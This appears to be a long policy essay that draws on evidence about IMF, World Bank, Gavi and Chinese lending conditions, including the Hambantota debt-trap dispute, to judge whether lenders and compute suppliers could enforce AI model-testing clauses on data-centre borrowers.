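Research on single conditions has found clearer results. In *International Demands for Austerity* (2019), Stephanie Rickard and Teri Caraway compared IMF programmes that required public-sector reform with those that did not. All the governments had turned to the IMF, so the study compared troubled economies with each other. Governments with the condition spent less on public wages, but domestic political pressure kept the cuts from lasting. The comparison could still mislead if the IMF tends to set this condition for governments that were about to cut wages anyway.

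*Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion* (2017), by Allison Carnegie and Nikolay Marinov, uses a natural experiment in the European Union. EU governments take six-month turns chairing the Council, where their ministers meet. When a country's former colonial ruler held the chair during budget negotiations, that country got considerably more EU aid. The governments agree on the order in advance, so the extra aid did not depend on whether the recipient was in crisis or ready to reform. Human rights and democracy improved in the countries that received it, but the gains faded after the extra aid ended. Carnegie and Marinov attribute the improvements to the conditions on the aid, which is plausible, but the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of the money.

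The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency founded in 2004, rewarded countries for what they had already done. It scored poor countries on published indicators, including corruption, health spending and trade policy, and generally gave large grants only to those that did better than most of their peers. A country that scored badly on corruption would normally fail whatever its other scores. *Does conditionality work?* (Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, 2012) compared corruption scores in countries with and without a chance of qualifying, before and after the United States announced the scheme. Countries with a chance improved strongly soon after the announcement. The effect weakened later, apparently because governments became less sure how much money would come and when. A compute supplier that changed its delivery dates every year could weaken its influence on borrowers in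 the same way.

The ADB's figures look even better. The average success rate of its policy loans rose from 35 percent in 2008–2010 to 83 percent in 2017–2020, after it had largely switched to prior actions. Some of the rise comes from how success is counted, since under prior actions the government has already finished the reforms when the bank approves the loan. The ADB also moved its lending from financial reform towards public management, which raised the success rate. The Evaluation Cooperation Group warns that it is hard to attribute progress to the loans themselves. It says studies of similar World Bank loans have a further problem, because the Bank requires a stable economy before it lends, so its borrowers may have been doing well already.

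Technical help may matter as much as the money. The ADB's evaluators say reform also needs good analysis and technical support, and 83 percent of the bank's policy loans between 2008 and 2017 came with at least one technical assistance project. An AI safety condition could likewise come with training and loaned equipment for local evaluators.

Morrissey (2002) argues in *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality* that conditions cannot make an unwilling government sustain a reform, but that aid has had some influence on the policies governments choose. This position fits most of the results above.

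### Conditions on projects

A loan for a data centre is more like a loan for a power station than a policy loan. The lender pays for one site, can inspect it and can spread its payments over the construction period. The lender's staff also seem to make more difference to investment projects than to policy loans. Dollar and Svensson cite research by Klaus Deininger and colleagues which found that more preparation and supervision was associated with better results in World Bank investment projects.

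The best-known conditions on projects are environmental and social safeguards. In 2010 the World Bank's evaluators concluded that these safeguards had helped avoid or reduce large-scale harm. But the evaluators judged environmental and social supervision inadequate in more than a third of projects, with unrealistic ratings and poor or missing monitoring. An AI testing plan could have the same problem if the lender studied it carefully before approving the loan but nobody looked at it again after the data centre opened.

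The Bank does sometimes impose serious penalties. In December 2015 it cancelled its funding for a road project in Uganda after reports that construction workers had sexually abused local girls. Residents had complained to the Inspection Panel, which the Bank set up in 1993. The panel investigates whether the Bank followed its own policies, not how the borrower behaved.

The World Bank's Inspection Panel hears complaints from people in the borrowing country, who can see what happens when a road is built near them. The victims of a cyberattack might live on another continent and not know where the attacker trained the model. An equivalent panel for AI would have to accept complaints from abroad, and would probably learn more from the data centre's employees than from the victims.

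Complaints can also affect what a bank finances next. Mark Buntaine's *Giving Aid Effectively* (2016), a study of how development banks respond to poor environmental results, argues that complaint procedures and other oversight can steer banks away from risky projects. That protects people from bad projects without necessarily changing how borrowers run existing ones. After a scandal over a dangerous model, a lender might simply stop financing data centres that can train large models.

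Borrowers may also be able to escape a condition without changing lender, by asking for a different type of loan. Some observers think that tougher safeguards in the 2000s led some Asian governments to ask the ADB for policy loans instead of infrastructure loans, although the bank's evaluators did not fully test the idea.

Chad's oil pipeline is probably the best warning for anyone who plans to enforce a condition after delivery. In 2000 the World Bank agreed to help finance a pipeline from Chad's oilfields through Cameroon to the sea. Chad had already passed a law in return, which reserved most of its oil revenue for health, education and other public needs and saved some for future generations. Oil began to flow in 2003. Chad weakened the law around the end of 2005, and the Bank suspended its loans. They reached a new agreement in 2006, but in 2008 Chad repaid the Bank's pipeline loans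 early and the Bank withdrew.

The hypothetical data-centre clause also relies on the lender's threat to demand early repayment. That threat stopped working in Chad because the pipeline had made the government rich enough to pay. Most data-centre borrowers would find repayment harder, because few centres would earn that much and their chips lose value quickly. But a borrower with a profitable centre or a wealthy ally could also pay off the loan and escape the testing requirement.

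### Vaccines and the problem of paying for numbers

Some donors have tried to avoid arguments about policy by paying for results. Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, began one of the first such schemes in 2000. Governments could spend the money however they liked as long as immunisation kept rising. They received start-up funding for two years and then a payment for each additional child immunised, according to Gavi's *Immunisation services support*. The rate was $20 per additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. If a government had immunised 400,000 children in the starting year and later reported 450,000, it would earn $1 million.

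Gavi's scheme gave governments a simple goal and let them choose how to meet it. But Gavi relied on figures from the same governments that received the money.

Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, compared official figures with the results of household surveys. By 2006 Gavi had made payments under the scheme to 51 countries:

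> Official reports: 13.9 million additional children; Gavi paid $290 million
>
> Surveys: 7.4 million additional children; at $20 each, Gavi would have paid about $150 million

Gavi therefore paid about $39 for each additional child in the survey estimate. That estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.7 million to 9.2 million children, but even the top of the range is far below the official count. Six countries overstated their gains about fourfold, ten overstated them more than twofold, and 23 overstated them by less than that. Eight reported smaller gains than the surveys found. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was almost 100 percent, while surveys put it close to 50 percent.

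Official figures had also been too high during an earlier campaign for universal immunisation, so the gap alone does not prove that the payments caused over-reporting. But Lim and colleagues found that the gap was significantly larger when a country was in the scheme, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time. Coverage was rising around the world, so the study cannot show how many of the 7.4 million children would have been immunised anyway.

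Gavi suspended further payments while experts reviewed the findings. It said its board had deliberately chosen government data because it needed timely figures and wanted to strengthen national record-keeping rather than build a separate system. It also argued that household surveys tend to give lower figures, perhaps because they rely on mothers to remember each vaccination. An independent evaluation commissioned in 2007 had found that the scheme helped raise immunisation rates. Gavi's later review, *Immunisation services support ISS update*, reported no evidence that anyone had misappropriated the money. Most of the sum in question, about $33 million, was for one country, which had received only half of it.

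Outside experts disagreed about how much to conclude from the pattern. David Bishai of Johns Hopkins University called it "suggestive, but not conclusive", according to HealthDay's *Independent audit of global child immunizations urged*. The Center for Global Development thought the true figures in most countries probably lay between the surveys and the official data, but accepted that the official figures were too high. Sandefur and Glassman later cited the scheme in *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (2014) as an example of governments misreporting to foreign donors.

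Sandefur and Glassman also found that governments themselves can receive false figures. When some African countries replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil, official enrolment figures diverged from survey results. An AI regulator could be misled in the same way if a university lab got more computing time for every model it said it had tested. The lab might overstate the number, and the regulator might pass it to the supplier in good faith.

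Gavi's scheme had ended by 2014, when McQueston's *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* welcomed the alliance's new approach to checking data. The post cited a World Bank health programme whose experience suggested that independent checks need not cost too much. Vaccination is easier to check than AI training, however, because researchers can visit households and ask about children, whereas no similar survey exists for models that a developer trained in private and never reported.

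### Which duties a lender could expect to see carried out

Governments are most likely to do what a lender asks when they can be seen to do it before the money arrives. An AI lender could ask for a law on large training runs, a staffed testing office and contracts that bind the data centre's tenants, and could confirm each one before paying. A promise to test every new model for ten years is less likely to be kept. In past cases, wage cuts and human rights gains both faded, and Chad kept its oil-revenue law for only a few years. For long-term commitments, the lender would do better to provide something the recipient wants every year, such as cloud time or evaluators' salaries.

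Reported numbers can improve quickly even when developers' practices change little. A supplier that paid for each completed test would encourage developers to run many easy tests, or to report tests they never ran. It would be safer to pay evaluators a fixed salary and release the next year's computing time only after an outside assessor had repeated some of their work. The choice of recipient also matters, because a country whose regulator already wants to test models would be more likely to continue testing after the loan ends. The lender's money would mainly help such a country start sooner and test more.

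## Do rival lenders weaken conditions?

A recipient that dislikes a supplier's terms can look for another supplier. Borrowers have had more choice of lenders since about 2000, when China began lending heavily to developing countries and asking for few policy reforms in return. If Chinese loans weakened the conditions on Western ones, competition among compute suppliers could weaken a testing clause in the same way.

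Rival lenders could weaken conditions in several ways. The World Bank might write fewer conditions to keep a customer. A borrower might sign the usual conditions but take them less seriously because it could replace the money. Or it might turn the Bank down and borrow elsewhere. In the earlier model, a better outside option (*R*) makes all of these more likely. A compute supplier would notice a lost sale immediately, but it might not learn for years that a recipient had stopped testing its models.

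### Fewer conditions in the contract

Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, counted the conditions on World Bank loans to African countries between 1980 and 2013. Loans had fewer conditions if the country had received more Chinese aid the year before. Hernandez allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. The second adjustment matters because the Bank was cutting conditions anyway. The average African loan had 36.5 conditions in 1988 and 7.6 in 2013.

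In the published abstract, Hernandez puts the effect at 15 percent fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. That would be enormous, and it isn't what the study measured. In a 2015 version of the paper, Hernandez explains that the estimate, there 16 percent, is for a one-unit rise on a logarithmic scale, which means about 2.7 times as much aid. For example:

> Chinese aid rises from $10 million to $27 million a year
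>
> Conditions on the next World Bank loan fall from 20 to about 17

Even this estimate is probably too large. The numbers in the results table look like counts of conditions, but Hernandez reads them as percentages. Read the same way, the table would mean that a loan covering one more policy area had about 260 percent more conditions, which is unlikely. Hernandez also reports an equally unlikely 219 percent increase in conditions from slightly more French aid. If the table does count conditions, the fall is only about 0.15 of a condition, though it would be larger for a country that went from no Chinese aid to a large amount.

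The result also loses statistical significance in one version of the analysis, and it appears only in low-income countries, although Hernandez had expected richer borrowers to bargain harder. The figures for Chinese aid come from media reports because China did not publish a breakdown by country.

Maroof (2020) extended the analysis to 132 countries between 2001 and 2014 in *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, counting binding prior actions separately from non-binding benchmarks. African countries with more Chinese aid had fewer prior actions, but Maroof found no clear link in other regions. The regional samples were fairly small, so Maroof could have missed a modest effect. Still, the African results may be a poor guide to Indonesia or Brazil, where compute suppliers are competing for larger markets.

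Counting conditions gives a new budget form the same weight as a new anti-corruption court, so McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency* looked at which conditions borrowers avoid. It covers 807 World Bank projects from 2004 to 2017 and measures a country's closeness to China by its UN votes and its number of Chinese aid projects. Governments closer to China accepted fewer conditions overall, and fewer on the rule of law and public administration, which can threaten an authoritarian leader's hold on power. An increase of one standard deviation in the distance between a country's UN votes and China's was associated with 1.1 more public-administration conditions, compared with an average of 2.1 among projects that had any.

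The main weakness of McLean's study is that some of the apparent Chinese influence may be a general trend at the Bank. The average number of conditions fell from 12 to 8 over the period as Chinese lending spread, and the analysis distinguishes only between the years before and after 2012. McLean also cites a study by Clark and Dolan that found no effect of Chinese aid on how demanding the Bank's conditions were.

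If McLean is right, a government with an offer from a rival lender would push hardest against the parts of an AI clause that could embarrass or constrain it. It might accept tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons but refuse to let a foreign assessor see the police's facial recognition system.

People who negotiate for Western donors report less pressure than these studies suggest. Swedlund (2017), in *Is China eroding the bargaining power of traditional donors in Africa?*, surveyed 49 heads of donor agencies' offices in 15 African countries. Twenty percent said the possibility of Chinese money reduced their bargaining power, 47 percent said it did not, and 33 percent were unsure. They were hardly more likely to report a loss in countries where China had lent more. Swedlund's case studies of Ghana, Tanzania and Uganda suggest this is because China mostly paid for different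 things than Western donors did, and often supported Chinese businesses.

The respondents may have disliked admitting weakness, even anonymously. They may also have missed a gradual change, since an official who never proposes an unpopular condition will not see a government reject it. So the survey does not rule out a small reduction in conditions, but it makes a collapse in Western influence unlikely.

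### Conditions that borrowers sign and neglect

Watkins (2022), in *Undermining Conditionality?*, examined how Chinese assistance affects compliance with World Bank project agreements. As McLean summarises the argument, Chinese assistance gives borrowers another source of money and so less reason to do what the Bank asks. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a government that is short of money and staff may fall behind on its World Bank projects and also ask China for help. Chinese assistance would then seem to have caused a problem that already existed.

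The end of the Cold War provides the opposite test, because a major rival disappeared. In *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004), Thad Dunning studied aid and democracy in sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997. Countries that received more Western aid became slightly more democratic, but only from 1987 onward. Dunning argues that this is because Western governments could not credibly threaten to cut off an African ally while the Soviet Union might support it instead. Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire, kept receiving Western loans through the 1980s despite repeatedly breaking agreements. Once the Soviet Union stopped competing for allies, donors had less to lose by withholding money, and recipients had more reason to believe their threats.

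At the same time, African governments ran out of money, protesters demanded elections and rulers who depended on Soviet support lost it. Any of these changes could have helped democracy without Western conditions. McLean also cites research by Gibson and colleagues, who credit a shift towards technical assistance, which leaders could not easily hand out to their supporters.

In Dunning's explanation, a rival can also make the supplier less willing to punish a breach, so *w* falls as well as the recipient's potential loss. If American officials discovered that a Kenyan data centre was skipping its tests, they might still oppose a suspension for fear that Huawei would take over the site. A comparison of offers would miss this effect, because it could occur even if Huawei had made no offer.

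### Borrowers who go elsewhere

Angola is the best-known case of a country that chose China over conditional loans. After its civil war ended in 2002, the IMF and the World Bank offered help with rebuilding if the government opened its markets, published more about its finances and stopped using oil as security for short-term loans. China then offered a $2 billion loan, secured on oil and repayable over 17 years. According to Hernandez, Chinese aid commitments to Angola totaled about $14.5 billion by 2010. Swedlund doubts that Angola needed the money, since it had plenty of oil revenue.

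Angola is missing from Hernandez's main analysis because the World Bank's database had no information on its conditions. More generally, a study that counts loan conditions can include only countries that took a loan. A government that leaves because of the conditions drops out of the data, so it isn't counted as a country with fewer conditions. A supplier that looked only at its signed compute contracts would also miss the governments that left because of its conditions.

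Western lenders can also prevail over a rival's offer, as they did in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2008 the country negotiated a $9.2 billion minerals and infrastructure deal with Chinese companies, worth at least 90 percent of its annual output. The deal would have disqualified it from large-scale debt relief by Western lenders. The government wanted that relief as well, so it cut the package to $6.2 billion and stopped offering mining assets as security. The Western lenders prevailed because China could not easily replace the debt relief they were offering.

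Borrowers who leave for a rival lender may also come back. *The Political Economy of Chinese Debt and IMF Conditionality* notes that those who turn to China eventually return to the IMF. Angola did so in 2009 after oil prices fell. After its 2011 revolution, Egypt turned down a $3 billion loan from the IMF and the World Bank when Qatar and Saudi Arabia offered $1 billion without conditions. But it borrowed $12 billion from the IMF in 2016. A compute supplier might also get a second chance to set safety requirements, though any model a developer released in the meantime would stay in circulation.

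These are individual cases, and total lending changed less. In *China in Africa*, Humphrey and Michaelowa (2018) combined statistics with interviews of officials in three African countries and found that total lending by the World Bank and the African Development Bank to a country changed little when China lent it more. The exceptions were the small minority of China's African borrowers that no longer qualified for the banks' cheapest loans. In those countries, both total lending and the types of project shifted. Lending totals are a rough measure, though, because a bank could keep its total steady by replacing a refused loan with one on easier terms.

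Most poor countries seem to have taken Chinese money in addition to Western loans. But according to Swedlund, many governments prefer China when they have to pick one lender for a project. A national data centre may well be such a project. Cloud services are easier to combine, since a ministry can use a Chinese company for payroll and an American one for research.

Traditional donors have also changed what they offer. Zeitz (2020), in *Emulate or differentiate?*, used data on more than 100 countries and found that the World Bank put a larger share of its projects into infrastructure-heavy sectors in countries where China lent more. The Bank may have been responding to competition, or governments that wanted roads and power stations may have asked every lender for them. Kilama (2016), in *Evidences on Donors Competition in Africa*, found that rich Western countries and Japan gave more aid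 to African countries with more Chinese projects between 2000 and 2011. This seems to conflict with Humphrey and Michaelowa, who found that such aid did not respond to China. Kilama's result may not reflect competition, since countries with fast-growing economies or valuable minerals may attract every donor.

If development banks respond to Chinese data-centre loans by making more of their own, they will have more contracts in which to put a testing clause, but their staff will also be under more pressure to close deals quickly. Speed is one of China's advantages. Abdoulaye Wade, then president of Senegal, wrote in 2008 that a contract that took five years to agree with the World Bank took three months with the Chinese authorities. A lender could therefore keep the tests and still make its offer more attractive by preparing a standard testing clause in advance.

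Chinese loans are less available as an alternative than they used to be. *China’s infrastructure finance in Africa* (Foster, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a decline in Chinese lending to governments and a move away from very large projects. In energy, the World Bank has lent more than China since 2019, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Will the World Bank be a partner for a just energy transition* (2025). The Bank committed over $9 billion to renewable energy and hydropower, compared with $1 billion from Chinese development lenders. AidData's *Belt and Road Reboot* also counts 94 infrastructure projects, worth $56 billion in loans and grants, that were suspended or cancelled after China had committed the money.

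But digital technology is one of the areas Beijing now favours, so lending for data centres may hold up better than lending for railways. Most of the research above covers China's expansion between 2000 and 2017, so it probably overstates the pressure from Chinese loans today and offers little evidence about pressure from Chinese technology companies.

### Lenders that agree on common terms

Suppliers can limit competition by agreeing not to undercut each other. Western governments tried this in the 1970s, when their export-credit agencies, which finance foreign purchases of their countries' goods, were competing to offer the cheapest loans. The OECD Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits has limited this competition since 1978. It sets minimum interest rates and fees and maximum repayment periods, and normally requires a down payment of at least 15 percent. The 11 participants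 are the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye.

The Arrangement is formally a gentlemen's agreement, though the EU has made it law for its members. An agency that wants to offer easier terms has to tell the others, who can then match them, so it gains little by undercutting them. Participants have another reason to comply, because world trade rules treat export loans that follow the Arrangement's interest-rate rules as legal subsidies. The Arrangement has lasted almost fifty years and has greatly reduced the use of subsidised interest rates to compete.

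China never joined the Arrangement. It began talks with the United States and others on a wider agreement in 2012, but the talks stopped in 2020 without one. AidData reports that China has turned down nearly all invitations to follow the existing international rules on development finance. The Arrangement's members have kept their agreement, but competition from China has led them to loosen some of its terms, and in 2023 they gave buyers longer to repay. *The Latecomer's Challenge* describes another response, a programme at the US Export-Import Bank to help American companies compete with state-supported Chinese exporters.

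The outcome was different for coal. The participants restricted export credits for coal-fired power stations in 2015 and agreed in 2021 to end them for plants that do not capture their carbon emissions. Shortly before the second agreement, President Xi said that China would not build new coal power projects abroad. Chinese companies continued some projects already under way, but a country that Japan or South Korea refused could no longer count on China to build a new plant. Western pressure, the falling cost of solar power and China's own climate policy may all have contributed to China's decision. A common rule on AI testing would similarly be much stronger if China adopted it for its own reasons.

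The Arrangement mainly protects taxpayers and exporters from a subsidy race. The Equator Principles, a voluntary code for private banks, are closer to a safety condition because they protect people outside the contract. Ten banks, including Citigroup, launched them in 2003. A bank that adopts them promises to finance large projects only if the borrower assesses and manages the environmental and social risks. In poorer countries, the borrower must normally meet the IFC's Performance Standards. The bank writes these duties into the loan as covenants, and independent experts monitor the riskiest projects.

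About 130 financial institutions in nearly 40 countries have adopted the principles. They include a few Chinese commercial banks, but not China's two main policy banks or its largest state-owned commercial banks. No outside body punishes a bank that applies the principles badly. In 2016 several member banks, including Citigroup, were financing the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States when the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe and its supporters tried to stop construction. The dispute led to a revision of the principles. In 2024 Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and two other large American banks left, though they kept their own environmental policies.

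A similar code for compute would help mainly by giving banks a ready-made testing clause, so that no bank would have to justify one alone. Banks could leave the code when they began losing business over the clause. Governments could make leaving harder by requiring the clause in loans that their export-credit agencies guarantee.

### A chip clause in a private loan

In November 2026, two of those American banks were seeking a new kind of condition on their own. *Citi and JPMorgan reportedly add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report about a possible loan of up to $6.6 billion to Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore-based company owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital. According to the report, Citigroup and JPMorgan had added wording that made Bridge responsible for following American export controls on chips and the Entity List, a register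 of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology.

If Bridge broke the rules, the banks could declare it in default. Bloomberg's sources said the wording was more specific than the usual sanctions clauses in such loans. The parties could still change the documents. Both banks declined to comment.

Bridge had earlier sold computing capacity at a data centre in Malaysia to Megaspeed, which the United States is investigating for possibly smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Bridge told its lenders in February that it had replaced Megaspeed with another cloud company, Zenlayer. The banks' head offices in New York decided on the new clause before news broke of a relationship between Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. The report came out a day before the new American chip rule took effect.

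About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg that their firms had not changed their loan terms. They said American banks faced the greater risk if something went wrong.

This is a security condition, and nothing in the report suggests that Bridge would have to test any AI model. But the condition shows that private lenders who fear trouble with their own government will put a specific duty about AI chips into a very large loan, with default as the penalty. They could refer to a detailed law, so they did not need to invent a standard. A bank that wanted a testing clause would not have the same fear or an equivalent law.

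The different reactions of the lenders could also matter after signing. Large loans usually come from a group of banks, and lenders holding about two-thirds of the debt often have to agree before anyone can demand early repayment. Bridge's voting terms are not public, but an invented example shows the difficulty:

> Share of the loan needed to demand repayment: 66.7%
>
> Share held by the two American banks: 30%
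>
> Share they would need from other lenders: 36.7%

If the other lenders thought the breach was an American political problem, they might vote to leave the loan in place. The same could happen with a testing clause in a shared loan unless the clause let one lender, or an independent assessor, stop further payments.

### Changing lenders without changing chips

Bridge could presumably avoid the American banks' clause by borrowing more from Asian or European lenders, but it would still have to follow American export law as long as it used Nvidia's chips. A rule that applies to the chips is therefore much harder to escape than a covenant found only in a loan. To escape both, a borrower would need a supplier of non-American hardware.

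China could supply some chips, but each is less powerful than Nvidia's B200. On the November chip rule's scale, Huawei's published figures give its Ascend 910C a score of about 12,000 and its newer Ascend 950 about 8,000. The B200 scores about 36,000, so matching one on paper would take three to four and a half Huawei chips. Huawei compensates by linking large numbers of chips into a single system, but this uses more electricity, a serious drawback in a country with an unreliable grid. Developers may also have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips.

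Quantity is the other limit. Suppose China had exported 5 percent of its AI chips in 2025, using the highest of the production estimates that IFP cites:

> 805,000 × 5% ≈ 40,000 chips
>
> 40,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 13,000 B200s

That is less than a twentieth of the advanced chips that the United States has agreed to let Qatar buy through 2028. The 5 percent figure is invented, and China could decide to send far more to a few countries it particularly wanted as partners. But every chip China exported would leave one fewer for its own AI companies, which are short of computing power.

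Washington has also tried to make Huawei's chips risky to buy. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could break American export law. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced an AI system running on Huawei's chips, but the minister's office soon withdrew the remarks. A government that buys many American goods may decide that a Huawei cluster isn't worth the risk.

A customer could rent from a Chinese cloud company instead of installing Huawei's chips, but it could not rely on this to avoid American rules when training at large scale. Chinese companies working abroad have often rented Nvidia chips, and doing so above the November rule's limit now requires a licence. A Chinese cloud company would need to bring in Chinese chips to exceed that limit without American permission.

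### American lenders as rivals

Like China, the DFC, the American government's development lender, could compete with a lender that wants model testing. Congress renewed the DFC's mandate in December 2025 and raised its investment limit from $60 billion to $205 billion, according to allAfrica's *US DFC Commits $14.5bn to Investments Across Africa* (2026). The increase is ten times the $14.5 billion that the DFC has committed in Africa. Its largest equity investment so far is in the West Indian Ocean Cable Company, which plans to expand its data centres as well as its cables. The DFC can also lend for up to 25 years, far longer than AI chips stay useful.

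This money could support a testing clause, since a recipient with a generous 25-year loan has more to lose. But the DFC also has to advance American strategic interests, and officials may care more about winning the deal than about what the contract requires. The Trump administration is lending $100 million to Africell, an American-owned phone company in four African countries. *Washington lends $100M to Africell* (Akwagyiram, 2026) reports that the loan is meant to help American and allied suppliers build networks that compete with Huawei's. An official who had to show that Huawei had lost business would have little reason to risk the deal by asking for model tests.

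A government that disliked a World Bank testing clause might turn to the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) before turning to China. The two lenders could prevent this by agreeing on the same clause before either began negotiating. The DFC already uses the Performance Standards of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm.

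## Does debt give the lender control? The debt-trap dispute

When a government borrows for a data centre, the lender gains some power over that government. Critics of Chinese lending believe this power is the real purpose of the loans. If they are right, a government should be wary of a long loan for chips from any foreign power, and of any unusual clause, including one about AI safety. Researchers have checked the accusation against loan records and contracts, and their findings also show what kinds of pressure a creditor can apply.

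### The accusation

The Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney made the phrase "debt-trap diplomacy" famous in *China's debt-trap diplomacy* (The Strategist, 2017). He argued that China makes huge infrastructure loans to strategically located countries and gains when the projects lose money, because heavier debt gives it more leverage. He wrote that some countries were having to sell China stakes in the projects or let Chinese state companies run them, while others were repaying China with political support. According to Chellaney, China had pushed Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Thailand to block a joint Southeast Asian stand against its territorial claims.

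The debt-trap accusation is that China deliberately lends too much, that it takes assets when borrowers cannot pay, and that indebted governments do what it wants. Any of these could be true without the others. A lender might end up running a port it never planned to take, or win a government's support at the United Nations without taking anything.

### What happened at Hambantota

Chellaney called Sri Lanka "Exhibit A", mainly because of its port at Hambantota, on the south coast near a major shipping route. A Chinese company took over the port in December 2017, and *China's creditor imperialism* (The Strategist, 2017) presented the handover as proof of the debt trap.

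*Evolution of Chinese Lending to Sri Lanka Since the mid-2000s* (Moramudali and Panduwawala, 2022) reconstructs the history of the Hambantota port partly from the loan agreements. Sri Lankan politicians had wanted a deep-water port there since the 1970s. A Canadian firm studied the site in 2003, and a Danish firm in 2006. The Danish firm advised Sri Lanka to begin with bulk cargo and expand once the port was earning money. Mahinda Rajapaksa, who became president in 2005, came from the district and had promised the port in his election manifesto.

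China Harbour, a state-owned construction company, was already repairing the local fishing harbour after the 2004 tsunami. It lobbied for the bigger project and helped arrange Chinese financing. In October 2007 China's Export-Import Bank agreed to lend $307 million, and the two sides later fixed the rate at 6.3 percent. That was high for a development loan, but Sri Lanka was paying 8.25 percent on a bond it sold that October.

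The port opened in 2010. Rajapaksa ignored the Danish advice and borrowed again for a container terminal, this time mostly at 2 percent. Few ships came, and the port lost money every year. By 2016 Sri Lanka was short of dollars, had turned to the IMF and had $1.5 billion in bonds to repay in 2019. A new government, which had criticised Rajapaksa's projects, looked for a company to take over the port.

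*Debunking the Myth of ‘Debt-trap Diplomacy’* (Jones and Hameiri, 2020) reports that Sri Lanka approached Japanese and Indian companies without success. Its prime minister also asked President Xi for financial aid or for China to take a majority stake. Xi refused but promised to help find an investor. China Merchants Port then paid $974 million for 85 percent of a new company with a 99-year lease on the port. Sri Lanka's ports authority kept the other 15 percent and still owns the port.

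The lease did not cancel any of the port's debt. Sri Lanka put the money from the lease into its foreign reserves and used it for general needs, including repaying other lenders. The Treasury took over the port loans from the ports authority and kept paying them, and in 2021 it still owed about $805 million. Moramudali and Panduwawala found no clause in the port agreements that made the port collateral. So China did not seize the port for an unpaid debt or swap the debt for a share in it.

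### How much of the debt was Chinese?

The answer depends on which debts a researcher includes. In *Chinese lending to Sri Lanka* (Daily FT, 2023), the Sri Lankan economist Muttukrishna Sarvananthan disputes Moramudali and Panduwawala's figures and conclusions.

| Count | Year | China's share of foreign debt | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Hameiri | 2016 | 9% | Leaves out loans to state companies |
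| Moramudali and Panduwawala | 2016 | 16% | Includes the port loans |
| Moramudali and Panduwawala | 2021 | 19.6% | Also includes state companies' debts that the government guaranteed |
| Moramudali and Panduwawala | 2021 | 22% | Adds the central bank's debts, including a currency swap with China |
| Sarvananthan | 2022 | 16% | Divides the Chinese loans by a larger total that includes the central bank's debts |

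Sarvananthan's figure for China's share is probably too low. The total includes the central bank's foreign debts, but the Chinese part leaves out the currency swap, worth about $1.4 billion. Adding the swap raises China's share to about 19 percent.

A lender's share of the total debt is also a poor guide to how much it is due in a given year. According to Moramudali and Panduwawala, China received 25 percent of Sri Lanka's foreign debt payments in 2016, slightly more than the holders of Sri Lanka's international bonds. China's true share was somewhat lower, because the data leave out payments on local bonds held by foreigners. The port loans accounted for only 3.2 percent. Jones and Hameiri are therefore right that the port did not cause Sri Lanka's debt problems, but they go too far in calling those problems "unconnected to Chinese lending".

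Sri Lanka stopped paying most of its foreign debts in April 2022. By then, 47 percent of its debt payments went to bondholders and 20 percent to China. South Asian Voices' *Why Sri Lanka's Default Was Not Caused by China* argues that Chinese loans had helped delay the default. The port agreements counted a general halt in payments as a default, which let the bank demand early repayment. In 2024 the bank instead agreed to reschedule about $4.2 billion of debt.

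### Did China plan it?

Deborah Brautigam, a specialist in Chinese lending at Johns Hopkins University, called the debt trap a "meme" in a 2019 article, according to China Global South Project's *Deborah Brautigam Debunks the Chinese Debt Trap Theory in New Research Paper* (2019). In *The Chinese 'Debt Trap' is a myth*, Brautigam and Rithmire (2021) argue that the story misrepresents the borrowers as well as China, because it treats the borrowers as victims who did not know what they were signing.

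Jones and Hameiri explain why a secret plan would be hard to carry out. A foreign government normally applies for a loan, often after a Chinese state company has suggested the project, hoping to build it. The Commerce Ministry then consults more than 20 other agencies, while the Foreign Ministry has little say. The lenders have no staff in the borrowing country, so they rely on information from the applicant and the builder, who both want the loan approved. At Hambantota, two Chinese companies competed for the contract and reportedly recruited different brothers of the president to lobby for them. State companies also turn down projects that Chinese leaders want when the companies don't expect a profit, as they did with nuclear plants in Romania.

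This makes deliberate overlending unlikely as a general policy, but it doesn't show that Chinese lenders were careful or that China never takes advantage of a borrower's weakness. China looks worse in Jones and Hameiri's other main case, Malaysia. In 2016 Prime Minister Najib Razak's government needed to hide huge losses at a state investment fund. It offered Chinese companies contracts for a railway and two pipelines at inflated prices, and part of the money was to go towards the fund's debts. According to leaked minutes, Chinese and Malaysian officials agreed not to "waste time studying the actual project financials". Najib's side proposed the scheme, and Malaysia was never close to default. But the Chinese lender had a government guarantee, so it could expect repayment even if the railway failed.

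Sarvananthan accepts that China did not legally seize the port but calls its lending to Sri Lanka "quasi-predatory". The lending banks did not properly check whether projects could pay for themselves, and Chinese companies lobbied politicians aggressively. Sri Lanka signed the construction contracts before the loan agreements. Sarvananthan points to a Japanese-funded light railway that Sri Lanka suddenly cancelled in 2020. China Harbour then won a contract, without an open tender, for an elevated highway to serve the same area.

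Sarvananthan thinks the Chinese bank should have insisted that Sri Lanka use the lease money to repay the port loans. This complaint undermines critics' accusation that China swapped debt for the port, because such a condition would have made the deal look much more like a swap.

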